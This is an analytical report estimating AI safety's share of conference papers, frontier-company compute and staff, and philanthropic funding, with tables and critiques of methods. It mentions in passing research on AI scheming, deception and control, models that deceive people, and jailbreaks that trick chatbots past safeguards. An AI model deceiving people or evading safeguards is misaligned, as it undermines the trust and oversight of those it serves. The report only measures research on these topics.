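The tracker's 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year. ICLR (2026) reports 5,357 accepted papers, up from 3,704 in 2025, so the other 6,622 papers in the tracker's total must come from ICML. The three conferences have similar safety shares, and the share has risen almost every year, so adding NeurIPS will probably raise the 2026 figure slightly above 8.3%.

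The tracker's developers describe the change since 2019 as a 25-fold increase in share. The 2019 share is based on only nine safety papers, so if the language model missed another nine that year, the increase would be about half as large. Safety's share has risen almost ninefold since 2022, when the tracker has 48 safety papers.

### Differences in scope

The studies have similar counts of accepted papers. For ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS combined, the tracker and Silva have identical totals for 2020, 2022 and 2023, and their totals for 2024 and 2025 differ by less than 1%. The tracker has 7% more papers for 2021, a gap too small to affect the trend.

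The studies report different shares mostly because they count different things as safety. Silva's ethics class stayed between 5% and 7% of accepted papers throughout. Adding it to the safety class gives a total of 5.1% in 2020 and 12.4% in 2025. The 2025 total is close to the 12% that Chalkidis and Søgaard found.

The two totals match partly by luck, because they contain different papers. Privacy accounts for 23% of Silva's ethics papers and interpretability for 35% of the safety papers, but Chalkidis and Søgaard's published keyword list has no terms for either. One of their two largest areas is "information hazards", which includes whether models give factually correct answers. Silva classed research on truthfulness as reliability, outside both safety and ethics.

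Stanford HAI's responsible AI category is broad in another way, because it includes work on explaining or attacking any kind of model. Silva counted much of that work as reliability. In 2020 Stanford HAI's category contained 489 papers from six conferences, while Silva found only 352 safety and ethics papers at all ten.

The choice of conferences matters more for broad counts than for narrow ones. Only 63 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, so excluding those conferences would barely change the narrow total. But it would remove about a third of the ethics papers and lower ethics' share of papers in 2025 from 6.0% to 4.2%.

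Studies also differ in which parts of a conference they include. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* used 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, including workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials published in the proceedings. Silva excluded workshops, demonstrations and the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where some researchers publish safety tests. The narrow counts therefore miss some safety work even at the conferences they cover.

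### Keywords and classifiers

A keyword search matches words regardless of their meaning in context. "Risk", one of Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords, is also a standard statistical term for a model's expected error. Silva compared labels with Roytburg and Miller, who also started from keywords, and found that some papers Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety used safety terms in another sense, such as "conservative" reinforcement learning, which keeps a system close to behaviour it has already seen. The two sets of labels agreed for 97% of the shared papers at FAccT but only 37% at NeurIPS.

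Chalkidis and Søgaard searched conference papers for more specific phrases than they used for company documents, such as "child abuse" instead of "child". They had too many papers to check the matches by hand, and they say they were more interested in general trends than precise numbers.

According to the appendix of Stanford HAI's 2026 report, people reviewed the papers matched by the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model reviewed the rest. These checks can remove irrelevant papers but can't add ones the search missed. The keyword list includes "safety", "attacks", "red teaming", "interpretability" and "causality", but not "alignment" or "jailbreak", the usual word for tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards.

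Stanford HAI's count of security and safety papers rose by 23% in 2025, from 521 to 641, but the total number of papers at the six conferences grew by 36%, so security and safety's share fell from 4.4% to 4.0%. In the same year, safety's share rose by almost half in the tracker and by about 60% in Silva's study. HAI's result may differ because it uses a different category and because its keyword list lacks some of the field's newer vocabulary, which would make growth look too slow.

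False matches can also make growth look smaller. If 6% of all papers matched Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords by accident in both 2022 and 2025, the real share would have doubled, from 3% to 6%, while the measured share rose by only a third, from 9% to 12%. The 6% false-match rate is hypothetical, because nobody has measured how many false matches there are.

Silva's results show the same effect. The first screen deliberately kept doubtful papers, and its safety share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year. Silva takes this as evidence that the trend doesn't depend on how strict the screen was, which is correct in percentage points, since both series rise by about six. But the looser series rises fourfold, from roughly 2% to roughly 8%, while the final series rises 13-fold. The absolute rise is therefore much better established than the growth multiple.

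A language model can understand context, but it also makes mistakes. Silva checked the labels by having Google's Gemma 4 relabel samples of the papers. With the sample weighted to match the whole collection, the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases. They agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was important enough to a paper to keep it in the final count.

One of the researchers then judged the cases where the models disagreed. For the first screen, the researcher agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases, all of them papers that the study had kept but should have dropped. For the final count, the researcher agreed with the study's decision in 29 of 34 cases, so the second pass seems to have improved the results. But this test can't detect mistakes that both models made, because nobody reviewed the papers on which they agreed.

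The close match between Silva's 6.4% and the tracker's 6.1% is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two studies used nearly the same classes and closely related models and so probably share many errors. They agree less about what the safety papers study. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in the tracker from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability and related work formed the largest group in Silva's data for 2020. The studies covered different conferences, which explains some of this disagreement, but the disagreement also suggests that the early labels are especially uncertain.

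### Present-day concepts and older papers

Both narrow studies apply a recent idea of safety to papers written before that idea was common. Silva took the definition from companies' safety frameworks and from research agendas published in 2025. That definition covers the alignment, interpretation and security of "highly capable" systems, and few systems in 2020 would qualify.

Silva counts adversarial robustness research as safety research if it studies attacks on language models, but not if it studies attacks on image classifiers. A group that studied attacks on image classifiers in 2020 and attacks on chatbots in 2025 would enter the safety count only in 2025. Some of the measured growth therefore comes from researchers moving their existing work to language models.

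In Chalkidis and Søgaard's figures, papers on generative AI rose from about 15% of the output of the conferences they studied in 2022 to about 50% in 2025, a 3.3-fold increase in share. Safety's share in the tracker rose 6.3-fold over the same years. By this rough estimate, narrow safety grew about 1.9-fold relative to generative AI, although the sets of conferences aren't identical.

The broad count gives the opposite result. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about two safety papers for every three on generative AI in 2022, and about two for every nine in 2025. Many of the 2022 safety papers had nothing to do with generative AI, so these ratios aren't shares, but they show that the older, broader kinds of safety research grew much more slowly than generative AI research.

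Changes in how researchers write could also affect the narrow counts, because the language models labeled papers from their titles and abstracts alone. If researchers now mention safety in abstracts where they once mentioned only reliability or performance, the counts would rise even if the research hadn't changed. One test would be to have human reviewers label the full text of a few hundred papers from 2019 to 2021 and a few hundred from 2025, with the dates removed, and compare their labels with the models'.

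### Removing the disputed topics

Alignment training and interpretability account for almost half of the tracker's safety papers. Whether they count as safety research is open to dispute, because alignment training often improves a product as well as its safety, and some interpretability research aims only to understand how models work. The next table removes these and other topics from the safety count while keeping the total at 55,794 accepted papers.

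| What counts as safety | Safety papers, 2019–2026 | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 topics | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Without the 457 alignment-training papers | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| Also without the 657 interpretability papers | 1,214 | 2.2% |
| Also without the 298 adversarial-robustness papers | 916 | 1.6% |
| Only dangerous-capability tests, scheming and deception, control, and biological risk | 101 | 0.2% |

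Removing the two largest topics cuts safety's share roughly in half. If they made up the same proportion of safety papers in 2026 as in the whole period, that year's share would fall from 8.3% to about 4.3%.

Looser labels would raise the figure. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) sorts that conference's papers on language models into overlapping themes, including 503 papers on alignment and preference training, 415 on interpretability, and 225 on safety, jailbreaks and red-teaming. Depending on which themes count as safety, ICLR alone had anywhere from 225 to more than 1,000 safety papers, compared with the tracker's 999 for ICLR and ICML together.

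Silva found that only 2% of interpretability papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 22% of red-teaming papers. This gives some support to people who would leave interpretability out of a narrow count. But mentioning such harm in the abstract is a poor test of whether a paper belongs in that count. Silva did not treat a general reference to catastrophic risk as a mention of harm to people, and a method for detecting deception inside a model could matter a great deal even if its abstract discusses only the mathematics.

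Without interpretability and monitoring, safety's share in Silva's data is lower but grows faster, rising from 0.2% to 4.3%, roughly 20-fold instead of 13-fold. The starting point is only 15 papers, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but interpretability clearly isn't responsible for the upward trend.

The last row of the table is probably too low for some purposes. Researchers often publish work on scheming or dangerous capabilities as company reports, preprints or blog posts, which the tracker doesn't cover. Its developers also wanted to score how relevant each paper was to existential risk, but found that language models did this badly and that people sometimes disagreed.

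### Who writes the new safety papers

The growth in safety papers comes mostly from researchers outside the established AI safety organisations. The tracker's developers listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and searched for them in the first pages and acknowledgements of the safety papers. They then used a language model to check whether each match was a real connection or a passing mention.

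In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were connected to a listed organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the developers could retrieve were, or 16%. Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting point, but the share also fell between 2019–2025 as a whole and 2026. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers from the whole period had such a connection. Subtracting the 2026 papers leaves about 450 of 1,350 for 2019 to 2025, or a third, which is about twice the 2026 share.

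The established organisations and funders produced or funded 0.19% of all accepted papers in 2019 and at least 1.25% in 2026, nearly a sevenfold increase. Their share of safety papers fell only because other researchers' output grew faster, accounting for about 85% of the increase in yearly safety papers.

Some of the decline may come from gaps in the list. The developers estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only from 16% to about 17%. A more serious problem would arise if the list is less complete for recently founded organisations, because more dedicated safety researchers would then be counted as outsiders each year.

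The organisations' paper counts also depend on whether they include only research the organisations led or everything they took part in. The MATS fellowship led 48 papers, the Canadian research institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. Google DeepMind had at least one affiliated author or other verified connection on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The rules for deciding who led a paper were looser for nonprofits and universities than for companies, which favours Mila in the count of papers led.

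Charitable funding accounted for only a small part of the growth. Researchers thanked Coefficient Giving in 120 papers, about 5% of the total. The next most often thanked charitable funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, in 8.

Researchers in China may account for a large part of the recent growth. Stanford HAI counted 812 responsible AI papers from China in 2025, up from 322 in 2024, while the American count fell from 788 to 394. American output is unlikely to have halved in a year when the total rose by 19%, so a change in how papers are assigned to countries may explain part of the swing. Responsible AI is also much broader than the tracker's definition of safety.

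These results strengthen the objection that staff lists of known safety organisations miss many people who do safety work. Such lists will also understate growth in the number of people who do some safety research, though many newcomers may spend only part of their time on it.

The tracker's developers conclude that efforts to help the field should focus on making existing researchers' work better and more relevant, not only on adding papers and researchers. That may be good advice, but the counts alone can't support it. They show that outsiders write most of the new papers, but they don't measure whether those papers are less useful than those from established safety organisations.

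## Estimating how much frontier AI companies devote to safety

Counts of the whole field are a poor guide to the few companies that build the strongest models, because those companies use much of AI's resources but publish few papers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers five years of generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, and OpenAI wrote only about 1% of them. OpenAI could therefore double or halve its safety research without visibly changing safety's share of the literature.

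Outsiders have to rely on companies' publications, voluntary disclosures, and what staff tell journalists. The resulting figures differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. About 16% of the papers that Strauss and colleagues collected from companies were about safety or reliability. Anthropic estimates that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. OpenAI's best-known safety team reportedly received 1–2% of the company's compute.

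### Publications by three companies

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind had listed since 2023. A Gemini model read each title and estimated the probability that the item concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke counted an item as safety if its probability of being about safety rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to each company's results.

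The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. But the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts also averaged only about six a year, so relabelling one post would change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points.

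Finke doubts that these shares reflect effort. A post on a company's front page is not equivalent to a paper in an index, and OpenAI seems choosier than Anthropic about what it posts. Anthropic's safety share could also have fallen because its product teams began to publish more. One reader pointed out that the search missed posts that appear only on Anthropic's separate alignment site, which could explain part of the fall.

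Another commenter on Finke's analysis thought public data couldn't answer the question at all, because companies publish so little of their work on improving frontier language models. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its chatbots, which lowers safety's share of its papers.

Secrecy can greatly change safety's share of a company's publications. At a hypothetical company, safety makes up 10 of 100 research projects. The company publishes half of its safety work and a tenth of everything else, so 5 of its 14 papers, or 36%, are about safety. If it then publishes only a twentieth of its other work, safety's share rises to 53%, even though its research hasn't changed. Secrecy can also lower the share. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that they found it harder than before to get resources or permission to publish.

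### Companies and universities

Strauss and colleagues at the Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, covered more institutions. Their sample of 9,439 papers runs from January 2020 to March 2025 and includes work from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. With help from an OpenAI model, they labelled 1,178 of the papers (12.5%) as safety and reliability research.

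| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability papers | 383 | 795 |
| Other generative AI papers | 2,157 | 6,104 |
| Safety share, counting whole papers | 15% | 12% |
| Safety share, adjusted for authorship | 16% | 12% |

The adjustment divides each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues label the second row "all" generative AI papers, but the four counts add up to 9,439 only if that row leaves out the safety papers. Taking the label literally would give 18% for companies and 13% for universities.

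The 16% figure mostly reflects Google and Microsoft. After the adjustment, Google DeepMind (counted here with the rest of Google) wrote 63% of the company papers, Microsoft wrote 24%, and OpenAI and Anthropic together wrote 8%. The definition of safety is also broad and includes policy research and work on making products more reliable. By comparison, the Emerging Technology Observatory put safety at about 7% of all AI articles from Microsoft and Meta.

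Companies devoted a larger share of their research to safety than universities did, but they concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4% of all company papers dealt with risks such as misinformation, persuasion and errors in medical or financial uses, compared with 6% of university papers. Companies can therefore have a high overall safety share while doing little research on the harms their products cause once people use them.

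The study gives pooled shares, so it can't show whether safety's share rose or fell at these companies. Their total published output seems to have dropped between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may have held papers back for competitive reasons. Any trend after 2023 would partly reflect decisions about what to publish.

### The Superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

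Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that it never received anything close to that. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reset every quarter, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker put the team's share at around 1–2% in April 2026, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

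OpenAI later said it was still keeping the commitment, which it described as covering safety work in general, although the original announcement had linked the compute to the new team. If the pledge covered all safety work, outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI had kept it without knowing what the company counted as safety.

The team didn't know how to calculate the 20% either. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, an allocation of 1–2% would not have broken the promise until 2027.

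The pledge also referred to a fixed amount of compute, what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The next table shows how quickly that amount would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total compute if the total had grown 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as the combined computing power of the world's AI chips.

| Date | If safety got 20% of the 2023 amount each year | If safety got 5% of the 2023 amount each year |
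|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 6.1% | 1.5% |
| July 2025 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 0.6% | 0.1% |

Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, safety would have received less than 1% of the company's compute by 2026. The actual figure would probably have been even lower, since Epoch AI found that OpenAI's share of the world's compute grew during 2025.

The same growth makes the reported 1–2% harder to judge. If that figure refers to OpenAI's compute in mid-2024, it would equal about 3–7% of the 2023 amount. That is far below 20% but close to 5%, so whether OpenAI broke its promise in the first year could depend on a definition it never gave the team.

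### Compute disclosures in 2026

Anthropic gave a clearer figure in September 2026, when it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they allocate compute, how much AI research AI systems do, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic chose compute partly because it is among the easiest inputs to verify, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

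Anthropic's 6% estimate covers only one week, so a large training run that began or ended that week could change the share considerably. The estimate also excludes compute used to serve customers. In Gan's illustrative scenario, research of all kinds takes 55% of a company's compute. If that were true of Anthropic, safety would receive about 3.3% of its total compute. Gan's hypothetical company, which develops AI at full speed, gives safety 9% of its research compute, more than the 6% Anthropic estimates for itself.

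In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its new monitoring system for the riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This figure is unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023. Monitoring would take about 2% of OpenAI's total compute if the system covered a tenth of it, and 17% if it covered everything. In either case, the compute would be used to supervise AI systems at work rather than for safety research.

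The shares of staff, papers and compute devoted to safety leave out some decisions that may cost a company more than its safety researchers do. OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, and it put its largest planned training run on hold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed other costly decisions, including delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

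### Staff, budgets and policies

Staff numbers are hard to interpret even at a single company. McAleese's 2025 list includes 40 full-time equivalents in technical safety at Anthropic. That is 2% of the company's roughly 2,000 employees, a headcount taken from the study of IT consultancies. The headcount includes sales, legal and support staff, so safety's share of researchers must be higher.

Lists of OpenAI's safety teams became less useful for counting safety researchers in 2024. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research division. A list of safety teams would omit them whether they continued the same work or switched to something else. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. But a list of departures can't show whether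 the number of safety staff fell overall, because the company may also have hired people or moved them into safety.

Financial filings give much larger numbers but are even less specific about safety. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, but that total doesn't show how much will go to safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must balance its stockholders' interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. That duty doesn't set any particular safety budget.

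Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is the first in a planned yearly series that assesses the company against five aims, beginning with solving the technical problems of AI safety. The series would be a good place to publish the compute estimate, calculated the same way every year.

Safety policies mostly set conditions for training and releasing models. In Mowshowitz's account, the safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the third version of Anthropic's policy for dropping the company's commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change could affect how dangerous Anthropic's models become, but it wouldn't alter the number of people or chips assigned to safety.

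The grades in independent scorecards, such as the Future of Life Institute's index, don't measure staff or spending either. The index does cover far more of what companies do than the publication analysis does, and Finke calls it a much better version of that analysis.

### Research that also improves products

A company's safety share depends on whether you count research that makes models both safer and more useful, such as work on improving human feedback. That work accounted for 31 of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues found at three frontier companies. If it made up the same proportion of Anthropic's 6%, excluding it would lower the figure to 3.7%.

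Two proposals from November 2026 would classify this kind of work as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss real capabilities work. Both proposals aim to slow AI development by limiting capabilities compute, and such a limit would give companies a reason to relabel their projects as safety.

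Westover and Sheffield's rules suit that purpose, but not all the work they exclude from capabilities is safety research. They also exclude some narrow product development. A company could therefore report more "non-capabilities" compute by improving its billing software or app.

### Research by AI systems

Headcounts become less informative as AI systems do more of the research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Claude writes more than 90% of the code at Anthropic, according to The Decoder, and now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks there, according to the figure in Calvin's criticism.

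Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers. Safety's share of the staff is 10% in every row below, but its share of the work depends on how much AI agents help each group.

| Output per person in safety | Output per person in capabilities | Safety's share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 10% |
| Tripled | Tripled | 10% |
| Up by half | Tripled | 5% |
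| Tripled | Up by half | 18% |

Capabilities research may gain more from AI agents than safety research does, because a program can often check whether a model has become faster or more accurate, while it is harder to check whether a model has stopped deceiving people. However, a company can assign its agents to safety research, and OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher.

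Measuring the fraction of work that AI systems do wouldn't solve the problem. A reader of Redwood Research's blog objected that this fraction ignores how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. For example, a team with cheap agents might run a thousand minor experiments that it would never have assigned to people. Counting each one as a research task would make the team look far more productive than it was.

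Compute is a better measure of this automated labour, because every agent uses it. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute in the same July week. Splitting that 12% between safety and capabilities would show which kind of research its agents mostly do. Staff numbers would still matter, because people at OpenAI continue to set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

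### Disclosures that would settle the share

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could reliably account for its compute. The company would log every job with the person responsible, the type of chip and the hours used, then convert the hours to a common unit across chips. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects. An outside auditor would check the results.

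Dean and Larsen think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error would be small enough to detect a large cut in capabilities research, which takes 64% of compute in their hypothetical example. But it would be too large to measure safety research, since all non-capabilities research takes only 4% in that example.

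Measuring safety's share would therefore require more detailed categories and closer checks of the small ones. A company would need to publish:

- its research compute over a full year, divided into work that serves only safety, work that serves both safety and capabilities, and everything else
- the compute it uses for monitoring and safeguards, separate from research
- its research staff in full-time equivalents, in the same categories and across all teams
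- its spending on safety salaries, contractors and outside grants

If companies reported the work that serves both aims separately, readers could apply their own definitions of safety work. If a company reported 4% for safety alone and another 8% for work that serves both aims, its safety share would be between 4% and 12%. Companies would also have to use the same categories for readers to compare them.

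Outsiders are starting to get the access they need to check such figures. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators similar access and to have them track its compute allocation.

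## Comparing safety funding with private AI investment

Charitable funding for AI safety grew from about $9 million in 2017 to about $500 million in 2025, while yearly private investment in AI companies grew from $26 billion to $345 billion. For every $1,000 that investors put into AI companies, donors gave about 35 cents to safety work in 2017 and $1.45 in 2025. The figure was about $1.50 in 2024. It fell slightly in 2025 because investment grew faster than safety funding, which roughly doubled.

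These figures cover donations and grants for work on risks from advanced AI, including research, policy and training programmes. They exclude companies' spending on their own safety teams, and government money appears separately.

### Donors from 2015 to 2023

The Future of Life Institute made the first large set of safety grants in 2015, when it divided about $7 million among 37 research projects. Most of the money came from a $10 million donation by Elon Musk. In 2017, donors gave around $9 million in total, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*.

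Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, then became the main funder. Its money comes mostly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its grants helped bring total AI safety funding to about $40 million in 2019. By mid-2023 it had given about $307 million to AI safety, roughly 12% of its grants to all causes.

Four funders provided most of the money in 2022:

- Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million.
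- The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, promised about $32 million between February and August.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, gave about $5 million. Around 40% of its income came from Open Philanthropy, so it added only about $3 million of new money.

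These sums come to $115 million. But FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the Future Fund closed. Some recipients may never have received their money, and others had to return it. Without the FTX money, the total for 2022 is $83 million.

The totals for 2021 and 2023 are rougher. If funding rose by the same amount each year from $40 million in 2019 to $83 million in 2022, it was about $70 million in 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety nonprofit, received two cryptocurrency donations in 2021 worth almost $20 million, which could bring the total to about $90 million.

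In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round alone provided about $13 million. Open Philanthropy's safety grants were probably between $73 million, their 2022 level, and $120 million, halfway from there to their 2024 level. Adding about $3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund gives a total of $90 million to $140 million, with a midpoint of $115 million.

### The expansion since 2024

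Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was almost as large as Coefficient's 2024 total.

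Coefficient Giving attributes the increase partly to its staff's belief that AI could transform the world within a few years. It also expects many new donors and wants safety organisations to be large enough to use their money.

The next table adds the other main funders. Most of the 2026 figures are estimates from the funders' public statements.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
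|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI grants | 29 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Three smaller funds | 19 | at least 6 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 499 | about 1,780 |

The three smaller funds are the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The $6 million expected in 2026 is for Manifund alone.

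Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, so most of its total is other people's money. Its running total for AI rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, and doubling that gives about $350 million for the year. The estimate will be too high if a few large gifts arrived early.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the only large new funder. It plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on all its causes, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). The $250 million in the table is a guess at how much of that will go to its "AI resilience" programme. That programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people, so a narrow count of safety funding would include only part of the $250 million.

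A comparable total for 2024 is about $230 million. Coefficient gave $168 million, Longview a little under $30 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and small funds a few million. This total omits Macroscopic, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, which together gave about $50 million in 2025 and may also have given money in 2024.

### Government money

Governments began to spend large amounts on AI safety in 2023. Britain set aside £100 million, then worth about $125 million, for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. The US Congress provided up to $10 million for a similar institute in 2024. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024.

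Adding the British taskforce's funding to the charitable total for 2023 would more than double that total, even though the taskforce may have spent only part of the money that year. The combined figure would look like a surge in philanthropy, and it would mix grants to independent researchers with the salaries of officials who test models for ministers. Reporting government and charitable money separately avoids both problems.

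Different funders' totals can overlap. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million, so an analyst who adds the two funders' totals has to subtract $5 million to avoid counting it twice.

### Errors in funding totals

Safety funders often give money to each other, or to organisations that pass it on. FAR.AI uses a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to make its own grants to academics and independent researchers, according to its *Grantmaking* page. Counting that money as both Open Philanthropy's giving and FAR.AI's would bring the total to $24 million, and counting it again as the recipients' funding would bring it to $36 million.

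The same problem arises when someone combines lists of donors and recipients. FAR.AI received over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the table above already covers much of that money. The simplest rule is to count each dollar only when it leaves its original donor.

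A second difficulty is that money committed in one year may be spent over several. Coefficient's recent commitments include $68 million for Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, over two. Annual figures based on commitments count all $138 million in the year of the decision, but if both groups spend the money evenly, only about $58 million goes to the first year's work.

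Funds also hold money before paying it out. Between December 2024 and September 2025, Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund raised $20 million and disbursed $11.1 million. Counting money raised would give a total 80% higher than counting money disbursed.

Safety funding commitments are more comparable to private investment than safety spending is, because both count money before it is spent. Measuring how much safety work took place in 2026 requires spending figures, which would be well below $1.78 billion.

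The largest errors come from totals that cover every cause a funder supports. Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. About half of that was for global health charities recommended by GiveWell, TNW reports. Treating the whole sum as safety funding would roughly double Coefficient's figure. (The numbers don't quite fit together. More than $1 billion for AI safety, $1 billion for health and over $150 million for biosecurity add up to more than $2 billion. Some of the figures may be payments and others commitments.)

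A funder's overall growth rate is also a poor guide to growth in its AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50% in 2025, but its AI safety commitments rose by 109%.

Public grant databases can undercount safety funding. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, puts Coefficient's AI safety spending at about $50 million in 2024, less than a third of Coefficient's own figure. Some grants are private, and outsiders may classify public ones differently than Coefficient does.

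Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much higher figure for 2024. It estimates that donors gave $9–15 billion to reduce climate risk in 2023, about 20 times as much as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Dividing by 20 gives $450–750 million for AI safety and security, at least twice the sum of the main funders' figures. Coefficient may be using a broader definition or may know of donations that aren't public. Either way, funding in any one year is much less certain than the totals in the table suggest.

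### The ratio by year

The ratio is safety funding divided by private AI investment in the same year. In 2017, safety funding was $9 million and private AI investment was $25.72 billion, a ratio of 0.035%, or 35 cents of safety funding for every $1,000 of investment. The investment figures come from the 2026 edition of the AI Index.

| Year | Safety funding ($ million) | Private AI investment ($ million) | Safety funding per $1,000 invested |
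|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 | 25,720 | $0.35 |
| 2019 | 40 | 58,180 | $0.69 |
| 2021 | 70 (up to 90) | 145,400 | $0.48 (up to $0.62) |
| 2022 | 115 (83 without FTX) | 113,010 | $1.02 ($0.73 without FTX) |
| 2023 | 115 (90 to 140) | 104,340 | $1.10 ($0.86 to $1.34) |
| 2024 | 230 | 151,480 | $1.52 |
| 2025 | 500 | 344,660 | $1.45 |

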